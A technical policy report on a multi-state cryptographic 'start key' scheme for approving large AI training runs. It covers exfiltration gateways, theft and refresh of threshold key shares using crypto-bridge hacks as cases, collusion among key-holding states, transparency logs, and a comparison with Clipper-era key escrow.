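Repeating a sample of the training steps would take a modest amount of compute. If the example run has a million steps, each takes about 3.1×10^20 FLOP. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 13 minutes per step, or nine days for 1,000 steps. As with reviewing requests, the harder part is building a cluster that both rival states trust.

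### Monitoring traffic in and out

Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would monitor every data connection between a facility and the outside world, hashing the contents and sending only the hashes to inspectors. Inspectors could later pick a hash and require the owner to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.

An owner might hide messages in the labels attached to each data packet, or in the timing of the packets. To prevent this, the gateway would overwrite the labels' free fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and release packets on a fixed schedule. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor the other supplied.

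So far this is a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits per second. Faster equipment for similar tasks already exists, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small engineering team would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

The gateway was designed for facilities that serve chatbot users, where answers can carry hidden information. In the worst case analyzed, a facility with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This leak should be much smaller at a facility that only trains models, because it doesn't send answers to users.

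The gateway is meant to stop an owner from secretly removing the results, but it does not reveal what the chips are computing. It depends on inspectors being sure that the facility has no other connection. For a start key, it would be most useful at the beginning and end of a run, when it could record the data that enters and let the states check that the weights that leave result from the training described in the transcript. A developer could still use a secret model inside the building.

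### The developer changes its plan in week five

After four weeks, the example cluster has done 9.7×10^25 FLOP and is about to pass the threshold. The developer finds that the model is poor at programming and wants to raise the share of code in the training data from 20% to 35%. Its engineers also want to replace a faulty routine that saves checkpoints.

If the authorization required exact hashes of the data and software, changing either would lock the cluster. If it specified only the chips and the budget, the developer could abandon the model and use the remaining 62 days to train a new one. No state would have reviewed that second run, which would take 2.1×10^26 FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

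The request should therefore declare ranges. Suppose it allowed computer code to make up 15–30% of the data, all of it from listed sources, and identified the software by the description of the training step suggested earlier. The table shows how the states might then treat different changes.

| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Repairing the checkpoint routine, or replacing a broken chip with a listed spare | Goes ahead, with a record |
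| Raising the share of computer code to 30% | Goes ahead, with a record |
| Raising it to 35%, adding a new data source, or increasing the compute budget | Needs an amendment |
| Loading undeclared weights, using unlisted chips, or training a second model | Stops the run |

The developer could repair the routine and move to 30% immediately, then file an amendment for the rest. A full approval takes about 40 days by the earlier estimate, which is too long for a run with 62 days left. A seven-day review of the changed fields seems more reasonable, and the cluster could keep working under the old terms in the meantime. The developer could also include a few alternative data mixtures in the original request, so that the states could review them together.

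An amendment should need the same signatures as the original authorization. Otherwise, bloc A and the neutral state could change a run after bloc B had approved it.

Even with declared ranges, the states have to decide how much unexplained behaviour to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta's training of Llama 3, which had about one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example cluster would have two failures an hour and about 4,300 during the run. A rule that stopped training at every unexplained interruption would make the run impossible. Reviewing every software change would also delay the run by about six and a half days if engineers made three changes a week and the cluster waited four hours each time.

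But even a small tolerance can leave enough compute to train another model. One per cent of the example run is 3.1×10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. Ten per cent is more than the 2.1×10^25 FLOP that Rahman gives for GPT-4.

The states could reduce both risks by using automatic stops only for conditions that a guarantee processor can check reliably, such as the list of chips, the budget, the dates and the description of the training step. Inspectors would handle disputes over data, or over a snapshot that does not match the transcript, and the states could withhold the next weekly licence if the developer had no good explanation. This might give a cheating developer up to a week of computing after being caught, but an honest one would have time to explain a mismatch before its cluster stopped.

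## Stolen, leaked and lost key shares: detection, refresh and replacement

A chip can check that a signature matches a public key, but not who made the signature. If a thief signs with five stolen keys, the chips will start the run just as if five governments had approved it. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, as assumed earlier, there is an 83% chance that thieves take at least one of the seven within five years. The states therefore have to plan for theft as a normal event, and for lost keys too.

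### What a thief or an accident gains

Under the 5-of-7 rule, the damage depends mostly on how many keys are stolen, leaked or lost. In the table, "share" also covers a state's own separate signing key.

| Event | Effect on the chips | How the states might notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has one to four shares | None yet | Traces of a break-in, or nothing at all | Refresh the shares or replace the stolen keys |
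| A thief has five or more | They accept any run the thief signs | An authorization or a large run that nobody recognizes | New public keys in every chip |
| Someone publishes a share | Four of the other six shares are now enough | At once | Refresh or replacement within days |
| One state loses its share | None, but two refusals now block a run instead of three | At the next signing or test | Rebuild the share or give the state a new key |
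| Three states lose theirs | They never accept another authorization | At the next signing or test | None, unless the states kept separate keys for changing the list |

A published share is more dangerous than one held by a single outside thief, because rivals can use it immediately. If a bloc B share appeared on the internet, bloc A and the neutral state could combine it with their own four shares to reach the quorum of five. An outside thief's chance of completing a quorum within a year would also rise about 14-fold, to 8.6×10^-5. Requiring two signatures from each bloc would give bloc B some time, since bloc A would still need a second bloc B key.

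### Keys that were separate only on paper

Most experience with stolen shares comes from cryptocurrency bridges, services that move assets between blockchains and often use m-of-n rules. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that thieves had taken more than $1 billion from bridges by June 2022 (Fortune, 2022).

The largest of these thefts was from Ronin, the blockchain used by the game Axie Infinity, which lost about $625 million on 23 March 2022. Withdrawals needed five of nine keys. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company Sky Mavis held four of them, and attackers who had compromised one employee got into the systems where it kept all four. The fifth signature came from a separate organization, Axie DAO, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. That arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so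 breaking into Sky Mavis was enough to get all five signatures.

Harmony's Horizon bridge required only two of five keys to approve a transfer. In June 2022, thieves stole two keys and took about $100 million, according to the security firm Halborn. Ducklin reports in *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys* that each key was stored in two parts, but the thieves got both. Two months earlier, the founder of Chainstride Capital had publicly warned that two compromised signers would be enough for a huge theft. He described the rule as two of four, as quoted in The Defiant's *Harmony Hit by $100M Hack in Latest Exploit of Cross-Chain Bridges*. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen each year, the annual chance of losing at least two of five is 2.3%, nearly 4,000 times the chance of losing at least five of seven.

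Multichain, another bridge, said that several servers jointly controlled its funds and that none held the whole key. Chinese police detained its chief executive, Zhaojun, on 21 May 2023. The team then found that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account and that nobody else could log on, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). In July, unauthorized withdrawals took more than $130 million, and the company closed (Blockworks' *Multichain*). Because every share was under one account, the team lost access to all of them at once, and anyone who could get into the account had the whole set.

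States could make the same mistake. If bloc A's leader stored its two allies' keys in its own vault with its own, one break-in would yield three keys, and the thief would need only two of the remaining four. On the assumed figures, the yearly chance of a stolen quorum would be 7.0×10^-4, more than a hundred times the chance if every key were kept separately. Each state should therefore tell the others who can administer its signing device, who supplied and services it, and whether anyone else may sign for it. Temporary permissions should expire automatically.

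### How a theft comes to light

Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice until someone uses the copy. The Ronin Network's operator had no system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft from its bridge six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether (Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*).

Microsoft failed to detect the theft of one of its most powerful signing keys. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, used the key to forge proof of identity and read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel, found that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such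 keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that an old key was still active.

The US State Department noticed the intrusion first, using an alert it had written for a log that Microsoft sold as a paid extra. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, but by March 2024 it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft was able to invalidate the key eight days after the State Department reported the intrusion because it controlled the servers that accepted the key, but states would have less control over chips in a rival's data centres.

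The State Department caught the thieves by watching how people used its mailboxes, and states could watch chips in a similar way. Each state would keep a register of every authorization it had signed and compare it with the chips' attestations, which would show the authorization they were working under. If the states sign separately, a government that finds its signature on an authorization missing from its register knows that someone has stolen or misused its key. A single joint signature would not show whose shares the thief had used. This check won't find a secret cluster that sends no attestations, so inspections remain necessary.

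States that share a key also need to monitor failed signing sessions. THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, lost about $10.7 million on 15 May 2026 through a weakness in its joint signing process. Groups of members share each of its keys, and in a group of 18, 12 must sign. The attacker joined as an ordinary member on 13 May, using specially prepared key material that passed the software's checks. According to THORChain's later reconstruction, the attacker deliberately made signing fail 864 times in two and a half days. Each failure leaked a little of the other members' shares, until the attacker could work out the whole key and sign alone.

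Automatic checks detected the missing money within minutes, but the attacker had already moved it. There had been an earlier warning, because one member was causing far more than its share of the failures, but nobody was tracking failures by member. THORChain's software used a threshold version of ECDSA, whose earlier flaws made it a worrying choice for rival states. The maintainers of the original code had fixed all three weaknesses in 2023 and 2024, but THORChain had not adopted the fixes because each weakness seemed minor by itself. Its keys for EdDSA, a relative of Schnorr signatures, were not exposed.

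Seven states would sign far less often than THORChain does, so failed sessions should be easy to notice. But THORChain estimates that extracting one member's share takes only about 16 sessions, and each session can leak information about every participant's share. If the states' system had the same flaws, a dishonest state that always signed with the same four others might need only 16 failed sessions to get a quorum of shares. States should stop signing and investigate after two or three failures.

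AI may make such attacks easier. THORChain's security team tried to reproduce the theft with the most advanced AI models available. The team already knew where to look and had the compromised shares, but the work still required two expert cryptographers working with the models around the clock. This result is weak evidence about what an intelligence service could do, and models released since the team reported it in July 2026 may need less help.

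The main danger for the seven states is probably that AI would let a service with few experts attack all of them at once, so thefts would happen close together. AI can also help defenders look for flaws, but six weeks before the theft, THORChain had paused its rewards for bug reports because it was getting too many poor reports generated by AI.

### Refreshing the shares

A theft may stay hidden for years, so states can replace their shares on a schedule without waiting for evidence. The idea dates to Ostrovsky and Yung's *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), which considers an intruder who moves between computers and may eventually infect all of them, but only a limited fraction at any one time. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applied the idea to shares like Shamir's. The holders periodically renew their shares without changing the secret, so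 a thief has to collect enough shares within one period.

The toy key from earlier was 7, under a 3-of-5 rule with the curve 7 + 4x + 2x² (mod 17). To refresh the shares, the states add a random curve that equals zero when x is zero, for example 5x + x². The new curve is 7 + 9x + 3x², so the secret is still 7:

| State | Old share | Value of 5x + x² (mod 17) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
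| 2 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 16 | 8 |

States 1, 3 and 5 have the same weights as before, 4, 3 and 11. Their new shares give

4·2 + 3·10 + 11·8 = 126, which leaves 7.

Now suppose a thief stole state 1's share before the refresh and takes the other two afterwards. The calculation becomes

4·13 + 3·10 + 11·8 = 170, which leaves 0.

The result is wrong, and the thief cannot correct it without knowing the curve the states added. No single state should choose that curve, but the states can build it together the same way they build a joint key. Feldman's check works here too. The disguised constant term has to be 8⁰, which is 1, so a state that publishes anything else is trying to change the key.

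Refresh leaves the public key unchanged, so it works even for chips with permanent keys. States that sign separately could also each divide their national key among three agencies and refresh the agencies' shares.

A 5% chance of theft per year is about 0.43% per month. The chance that a thief gets at least five of the seven shares in the same month is

21 × 0.00427⁵ × 0.99573² ≈ 2.9×10^-11,

or about 3.5×10^-10 over twelve months. The earlier figure of 6.0×10^-6 assumed that the states replaced stolen keys once a year, so monthly refresh cuts the risk about 17,000-fold. If the states never replaced anything, the chance of a stolen quorum over five years would be 0.8%. Quarterly refresh already brings it down to 2.8×10^-8 a year.

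These small numbers assume that thefts are independent. In the earlier example of a strong intelligence service that attacks in one year out of ten, monthly refresh would cut the yearly risk from 2.3% to about 0.0013% if the thefts were spread evenly over the year of the attack. But the service could first gain access to five states undetected and then copy all five shares on the same day, and refresh would not prevent this.

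### When refresh fails

Refresh works only if the intruder has gone; otherwise, each new share goes straight to a compromised computer. Ostrovsky and Yung assumed that defenders could detect infected machines as fast as the intruder infected others, and thought this reasonable in practice. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues explain in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* that, in Ostrovsky and Yung's model, reboots mark off the periods when a machine is clean.

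This assumption looks optimistic, given that Ronin took six days to notice its theft and Microsoft never established when it had lost its key. If half of all intruders stayed in place through every refresh, the chance of a stolen quorum would be at least 2.0×10^-7 a year, more than 500 times the figure for monthly refresh.

Changing the signers doesn't necessarily get rid of an attacker either. Drift, a cryptocurrency finance project, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026)). The security firm BlockSec concluded that the attacker had induced two of five signers to approve harmful instructions in advance and saved the signatures for later. While the attacker was preparing, Drift made a routine change to its group of signers. Four Pillars reports that the attacker again had valid access to two of the five by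 the day before the theft. The attacker apparently did not steal a key, but the case shows that new keys help little while an attacker can still reach or deceive the people who hold them.

A short refresh cycle may still be too slow. THORChain aimed to make an entirely new key about every three days, and the attacker needed only two and a half days. The attacker was also a legitimate member and would have taken part in any refresh.

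The states must also erase their old shares, because any five shares from the same period give the key, however old they are. If every state's backups kept all its past shares, a thief who broke into one state in March and another in October could find January's share in both, so refreshing the shares would add no protection. If three states reliably erased theirs, a thief could find at most four shares from any past period. But no state can prove to the others that it has kept no copy.

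Refreshing the shares can also go wrong. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on several published refresh schemes and proposed repairs. An error could leave some states with shares that don't work, so the states should make a test signature with the new shares before they erase the old ones. For seven states, refreshing every three months seems better than every month, because it gives most of the benefit with a third as many chances to make a mistake, and leaves time to rebuild the signing computers from clean copies before each refresh.

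### Lost shares and backups

If one state loses its share of a joint key, the others can rebuild it. Suppose state 2 loses its new share, 3. States 1, 3 and 5 can calculate the curve's value at x = 2 in the same way as its value at zero, but with the weights 11, 5 and 2:

11·2 + 5·10 + 2·8 = 88, which leaves 3.

If the three states sent state 2 those three terms unaltered, it could work out their shares, so they first add random numbers that cancel out in the total. State 2 then learns only its own share.

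A joint key therefore needs no backups as long as five good shares remain. Backups would also have to change at every refresh, since an old one would restore a useless share and give thieves another target. With separate keys, the other states cannot rebuild a lost key, but a quorum can add a new one to the chips' list. A backup nearly doubles the chance of theft, so it is worth having mainly when the chips cannot accept a new list.

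Lost shares are most dangerous when nobody knows about them. The IACR election trustee discovered his loss only when it was time to count the votes. If the states made a test signature every month and replaced any missing key at once, the annual chance of losing three keys would fall from 2.6×10^-4 to about 2.0×10^-6. The test message should have a format that no chip accepts as an authorization.

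### Sharing the same key with new states

Unlike refresh, resharing can change the group's members and the number of signatures required, while keeping the same public key. In the toy example, states 1, 3 and 5 multiply their new shares by their weights and get 8, 13 and 3, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. Each state then splits its number among the new members, using a parabola if the new rule requires three signatures or a cubic if it requires four. Each new member adds up the pieces it receives to get its share of the key. Shoup's scheme can reshare keys as well as create them, and should run acceptably for a group of this size if the membership changes only occasionally.

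Software that runs these protocols needs careful checking. In February 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits (2026) audited one such program and found two problems, both of which it rated as medium severity. Replacing the whole group at once produced invalid shares, and new members did not check some of the numbers they received.

A more basic problem is that old shares still work together. Suppose the seven states expel a member of bloc B and raise the requirement from five signatures to six. If bloc A, the neutral state and the expelled state have all kept their old shares, they hold the five that the old rule required and can still sign. Bloc B's two remaining members cannot prevent this by erasing their own old shares. The expelled state might even sell its share.

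If each state signs with its own key, a new key list makes an expelled state's key useless on every chip that installs the list. If the states share one key, reliably excluding a former member requires creating a new key and replacing the public key in the chips.

### After a thief gets a quorum

Refresh cannot help once a thief has five shares of a joint key from the same refresh period, because the thief can calculate the key and refreshing the shares does not change it. The states have to create a new key, install its public half in every chip and make the chips reject the old one. If the states use separate keys and a thief has exactly five, replacing one would leave the thief short of a quorum, but the states should replace all five.

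The states also have to get a new list accepted before the thief does, which is another reason for each state to have a separate key for changing the list. Each state should keep this list key offline, in a different place from its other keys. The list keys would also let the states recover if three of them lost their ordinary keys.

The weekly licences provide some protection while the states replace the keys. In the arrangement recommended earlier, the chips need licences from five national services, which use separate keys. If each service issues licences only for authorizations in its own government's register, a thief with five authorization keys cannot start a run without also having five licence keys.

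A host state that had stolen a quorum of key shares could stop the new list from reaching its chips, and inspectors would then have to install or confirm it on site. At ten minutes per chip, fifty inspectors working eight-hour days would need 42 working days for the example cluster. If the public keys were permanent, the owner would have to replace the chips, which would cost about $3 billion. Designers could include a spare public key and a fuse that permanently disables the old one, but the states would have another key to protect.

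### A response plan

The states should agree on their response in advance. In THORChain's system, any one member can pause trading for about an hour, and three can vote for a longer halt. A similar rule would suit the seven states, since any three can already block new runs.

1. One state suspects a theft or loss and pauses new approvals for three days. Any three states can extend the pause. Approved runs continue, unless the states suspect that one began with a forged authorization, in which case they withhold its next licence.
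2. Every state makes a test signature, examines its signing device and compares the chips' reports with its register. If a state cannot account for a key, the others treat it as stolen.
3. Each affected state removes the intruder. It rebuilds its signing computers from clean copies and cancels old permissions before anyone creates a new key.
4. If thieves may have up to four shares, the states refresh the shares or replace the stolen keys, starting with any that someone has published. They test the new ones and then erase the old.
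5. If thieves may have five or more, or if three states have lost their keys, the states use their list keys to install new public keys. They withhold licences from chips that still accept the old keys, and inspectors visit every large cluster. If the public keys are permanent, inspectors disconnect and guard the chips until the owner replaces them.
6. The states review every run since the last date on which they are sure the keys were safe. If someone has already trained a model under a forged authorization, new keys will not undo that, so inspectors need to find out who has copies of the weights.
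7. The states publish what they have found and resume approvals under the normal rule.

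## Collusion among key-holding states and how it could be exposed

Five governments that agree to collude can use their own keys, whereas a thief would have to steal five. The chips would accept the governments' signatures because they would be genuine. Collusion is less likely because the quorum needs members from both blocs, but a weak or dissatisfied ally might be willing to take part.

### What colluding states can do

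A colluding quorum of five states can approve a run on a secret cluster without telling the other two. The weekly licences would not stop it, since the same five governments run enough of the licensing services to issue them. The five could also approve every request from their own developers, however poor the safety evidence, and refuse everyone else's. Or they could sign two conflicting statements, such as a public authorization for the example run and a private one with the same serial number and ten times the compute budget. Signing conflicting statements can take as few as three cheating states.

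A colluding blocking group can't start a run, but it can stop a rival's or charge for its signatures. If the $3 billion of chips in the example lose their value evenly over four years, each idle day costs the developer about $2 million. To avoid a 30-day wait, the developer might pay the three states up to $60 million or give them access to the finished model. This kind of collusion is harder to expose than a secret run because every state has the right to refuse and can always cite safety. The states could publish their votes and compare how each bloc treats similar requests, but two runs are rarely similar enough to prove bad faith.

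A government might sign because it has chosen to collude or because a stronger state has threatened its trade or security. A bribed official might also sign without the government's knowledge. Bribery is the easiest of these to guard against. If a state split its key among three agencies and required any two to sign, a briber with an independent 5% chance of success at each agency would have only a 0.7% chance of getting two.

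Coercion is harder to prevent because the government itself gives the order to sign. Separate signatures also give a bully proof that a state obeyed. Hiding who signed, as secret ballots hide votes to protect voters from threats, would not help much in a group of seven where five must sign. If four states openly support a run and it goes ahead, at least one of the other three must have signed. If the run doesn't go ahead, the bully knows that all three refused.

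### Secret extensions of an old rule

Colluding states could also misuse the software extensions described earlier, which keep flexHEG chips working during a deadlock. Aarne and Petrie warn that after all the states had signed a stricter version, a few might secretly extend the old one for their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

Suppose the seven states lower the threshold for approval from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Four of them then keep the old software valid for another three months and use it on 10,000 hidden chips. In 90 days, they could use those chips to do 3.1×10^25 FLOP, about three times the new limit, without requesting approval.

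One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, but this makes it easier to block one and let every chip lock:

| Signatures needed to extend | Who could extend secretly | Who could block every extension |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any state | Only all seven together |
| Four | Any four, such as bloc A and the neutral state | Any four |
| Five | Any five | Any three |
| Five, with two from each bloc | Five, with two from each bloc | Two states in one bloc |

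Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this blocking power because it could force the other states to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules. For rivals, the arrangement in the last row gives the best protection against secret extensions, but it would let two allies threaten to lock every chip.

Another remedy is for chips to attest which version they are running and refuse to return to an older one, but the owner could then claim that the 10,000 chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying operating licences to missing chips. That would work only if chips needed a licence for all their work, including runs below the threshold, and if the host state could not issue those licences alone.

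Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research. The processor would have to create the key itself, since otherwise the state could keep a copy and sign elsewhere. Backup devices would need to share one counter, or two of them could each sign a different statement with the same number. The state would also keep the device in its own building and have much more reason to spend months breaking into it than into any one of 100,000 chips.

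None of these remedies is enough alone, but requiring signatures from both blocs and publishing every extension would make it much harder to arrange one in secret.

### Public logs that the chips check

The web already has a system for publishing signed statements. Browsers use certificates signed by certain companies to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011, intruders at one of those companies, DigiNotar, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, under which companies enter certificates in logs that anyone can search. Website owners can use these logs to find false certificates for their sites, although the logs don't prevent such certificates from being issued.

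A start-key log would record every authorization, extension and change to the list of keys. The log's operators hash the entries in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. To prove that an authorization is in a log of 1,000 entries, a developer needs ten of the intermediate hashes, or 320 bytes. The chip combines them with the authorization's own hash and checks that the result matches a root signed by the operators. A similar proof links an old root to a new one and shows that the operators added entries without changing or deleting any.

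If chips required such a proof, a secret authorization would be useless, and conflicting authorizations would both appear in the log. Browsers often accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate soon, but chips should wait until the entry has been added, because approval already takes weeks. The log would not stop five states from openly approving a dangerous run or three from blocking a safe one.

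If the colluding states also controlled the log, its operators could create a false branch containing the secret authorization, sign its root and send it only to the hidden chips. A chip inside a data centre receives only the messages its owner passes on, so it could not compare this branch with the public log.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) suggests adding independent witnesses. Before signing, each witness checks that the entries are numbered in order and that each contains the correct hash of the one before. Ideally, it also publishes what it has signed. The seven states could appoint 15 witnesses, such as universities and states without keys, and have the chips require signatures from ten. If every honest witness published what it signed, a hidden branch would need signatures from ten dishonest witnesses. However, any six witnesses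 could stop all new approvals by refusing to sign, and a government could order its own universities to cooperate.

Each chip should also store the last root it accepted. Once a chip had accepted a root from a false branch, it could never accept the public log again, because no valid proof would connect the two. An inspector who read the chip's memory would see that the stored root did not match the public log. This would expose cheating only on chips that inspectors can find.

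Owners could also show chips a genuine but outdated log. A proof of entry shows that the states approved a run, but not whether they have since withdrawn approval. The weekly licences should therefore include the log's latest root.

### Signatures that identify the signers

Once a suspicious authorization is discovered, separate signatures show whose keys approved it. Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call this the trivial kind of accountable threshold signature. Even if all five signers are dishonest, they cannot frame an innocent state, because they cannot sign for it without its key. This assumes that the signature scheme is sound and that each public key belongs to the state named on the list. A guilty government could still claim that someone had stolen its key.

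An ordinary joint signature does not show which states signed. Five colluding states could even pool their shares to rebuild the whole key, then use it again later without leaving evidence of who took part.

Boneh and Komlo designed a compromise that hides the signers from the public but lets an investigator identify them. In outline, the signers make an accountable signature, encrypt it, and add a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted signature is valid. A chip can check the proof without learning who signed. The tracer holds a secret key that reveals the signers' names. The combiner, which assembles the signature, learns them too, but even someone who stole the combiner's key could not forge a signature or frame an innocent state.

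The simpler of Boneh and Komlo's two efficient versions uses about a kilobyte per signature for seven states, compared with 64 bytes for an ordinary Schnorr signature. It also needs a new checking circuit, and a quantum computer could break it. Boneh, Partap and Rotem later built the first accountable threshold schemes whose key shares can be refreshed, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*.

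The states would also have to decide who could trace signatures. If five collude, only two are left to investigate, so any two states would need to be able to use the tracing key. But then any two could also identify the signers of an honest authorization. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) describes a version that divides the tracer's and combiner's roles among several parties. The states would then not have to rely on a single tracer, but they would still have to choose how many must agree to a trace, which they would not need to do with separate signatures.

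### Catching a state that sells its share

A state could also sell its share of a joint key. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical collector who pays $100 for each share and promises the sellers that nobody will be able to prove their guilt. With Shamir's scheme, the dealer knows every share and could frame an innocent holder, so a court could not rely on the dealer's evidence.

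In this scheme, each share has one part that only its holder knows and another that hides a secret known only to the dealer. The holder's part protects against false accusations, and the dealer's secret makes it possible to trace a sold share and give a judge evidence. The investigator needs both the collector's program for rebuilding the shared secret and the material that the sellers submitted. The scheme also assumes that the sellers are too few to rebuild the shared secret themselves, so it can't catch a colluding quorum.

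*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that a collector can easily build a program that defeats the tracing methods of all earlier schemes. It offers stronger schemes, which also work for rules more complex than m-of-n, such as requiring two states from each bloc. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for tracing when the collector's program can remember earlier tests. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier schemes assume everyone received a valid share, an assumption rival states would have to check.

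In *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024), Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues address collusion by a full quorum. Rebuilding the secret in their scheme requires computing a huge number of hashes. One computer can do this quickly, but they assume that several parties cannot do it jointly while hiding their shares from each other. At least one colluder therefore obtains proof against another and can report it. This deterrent fails if one party controls the whole quorum, for example a great power that directs four client states.

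Colluders might also agree to punish informers. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) prove that no whistleblowing scheme is unconditionally secure against colluders who can bind each other with penalties, even if informers are anonymous. Their alternative requires a small deposit from each participant and can withstand colluders who bind each other with deposits up to about m times as large, or about five times under the 5-of-7 rule. However, allied governments can threaten each other with penalties much greater than a lost deposit.

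A more basic problem with using these methods for a start key is that they protect a secret from being rebuilt, but five colluding states don't have to rebuild their joint key. They can run the normal signing protocol on a forbidden request without any state revealing its share.

Secure hardware creates a similar gap for a state acting alone. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for cryptocurrency wallets in which a secure processor holds a key that nobody sees and privately rents out its use, including to people who buy votes. A small key-holding state could make a similar deal with bloc A by setting up a device to automatically sign any request from bloc A's developers for a year. The key would stay in the device, so an investigator would not find a sold key share. Separate signatures would still show that the small state had signed, but not who had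 paid.

*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a countermeasure in which a key's owner proves that nothing restricts their use of the key. This seems to conflict with the seven states keeping their keys in hardware modules that never release them. Inspecting the signing devices would be more practical, though a state might refuse to let rivals examine its device.

### Which states would fear exposure

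Exposure deters collusion only if the expected punishment outweighs the gain. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, calculate the necessary penalty for committees that jointly decrypt blockchain transactions. If p is the chance that investigators identify at least one colluder and f is the penalty that follows, deterrence requires

p × f ≥ the total value of everything the leak makes possible.

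Suppose a secret run is worth $10 billion to five colluding states, and the others have a 40% chance of tracing it. To deter them, the penalty would have to be at least $25 billion, or $5 billion for each state if split equally. If the colluders instead sold a key that worked for ten such runs, the penalty would have to be $250 billion, which is another reason to limit each authorization to one run and to replace keys regularly. Members of a blockchain committee can post deposits in advance, but the seven states would have to rely on sanctions or expulsion, which the colluders' allies might block.

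Aarne and Petrie make a more hopeful calculation about two rival blocs. Suppose a bloc values winning the AI race 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and would have a 75% chance of winning if it broke the agreement first. If c is the chance that the renewed race ends in catastrophe, and losing and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c) = 1.125 × (1 − c).

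Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so a bloc should keep it if it thinks c is above about 11%. Aarne and Petrie give a similar figure, 10%.

The result depends on how quickly the other bloc can respond. Aarne and Petrie warn that if chips enforce the rules, a bloc that has secretly learned to unlock its own chips may gain a long lead while its rival works out how to do the same. If that lead raised the cheating bloc's chance of winning to 90%, c would have to be above 26% to deter it. They therefore think agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because each side could resume training as soon as it caught the other cheating. Requiring a start key makes a sudden breakout harder but sacrifices some of that stability.

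Logs and named signatures would work best against states that depend on trade with the others and cannot defeat the locks on the chips themselves. A host state that can defeat the locks would not need to collude with anyone, and its secret run would leave no signed authorization to trace. The other states would have to find the altered chips through inspections or their intelligence agencies, which Aarne and Petrie expect to search for violations much as they do with nuclear technology.

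## How the scheme compares with key escrow

Governments have sought a role in managing other people's cryptographic keys before, usually through key escrow. In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of a key so that an authority can later read the data it protects. Under NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), two agents each hold part of a key and release it only to an official who has shown legal authority for a wiretap.

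Unlike an escrowed key, a start key only authorizes a training run and can't decrypt anything. If all seven states pooled their signing keys, they could forge authorizations, but they could not open any of the developer's files. Delays also affect different people. When escrow agents are slow to respond, only the police have to wait, because the encrypted phone still works. When too few key-holding states respond, the developer can't start the training run.

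### The Clipper chip

In 1992, the American company AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary phone and encrypted calls. US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative with built-in government access. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. The Clinton administration announced the NSA's design, called the Clipper chip, in April 1993 and adopted it as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994.

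Two phones with Clipper chips agreed on a new 80-bit session key for each call and encrypted the call with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher. Each chip also had its own permanent "unit key". At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field", encrypted with a "family key" that all the chips shared. The field contained the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), the chip's serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). Police with the family key could read the serial number, request that chip's unit key from the escrow agents, and use it to recover the session key and listen to the call.

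The government split each unit key into two parts, both of which were needed to recover it (a 2-of-2 rule, in this report's terms). A computer picked a random number as the first part, compared it with the key bit by bit, and made the second part by writing 0 where the bits matched and 1 where they differed. If the key began 1011 and the random part 0110, the second part would begin 1101. Comparing the two parts the same way gives back 1011, but either part alone is consistent with every possible key.

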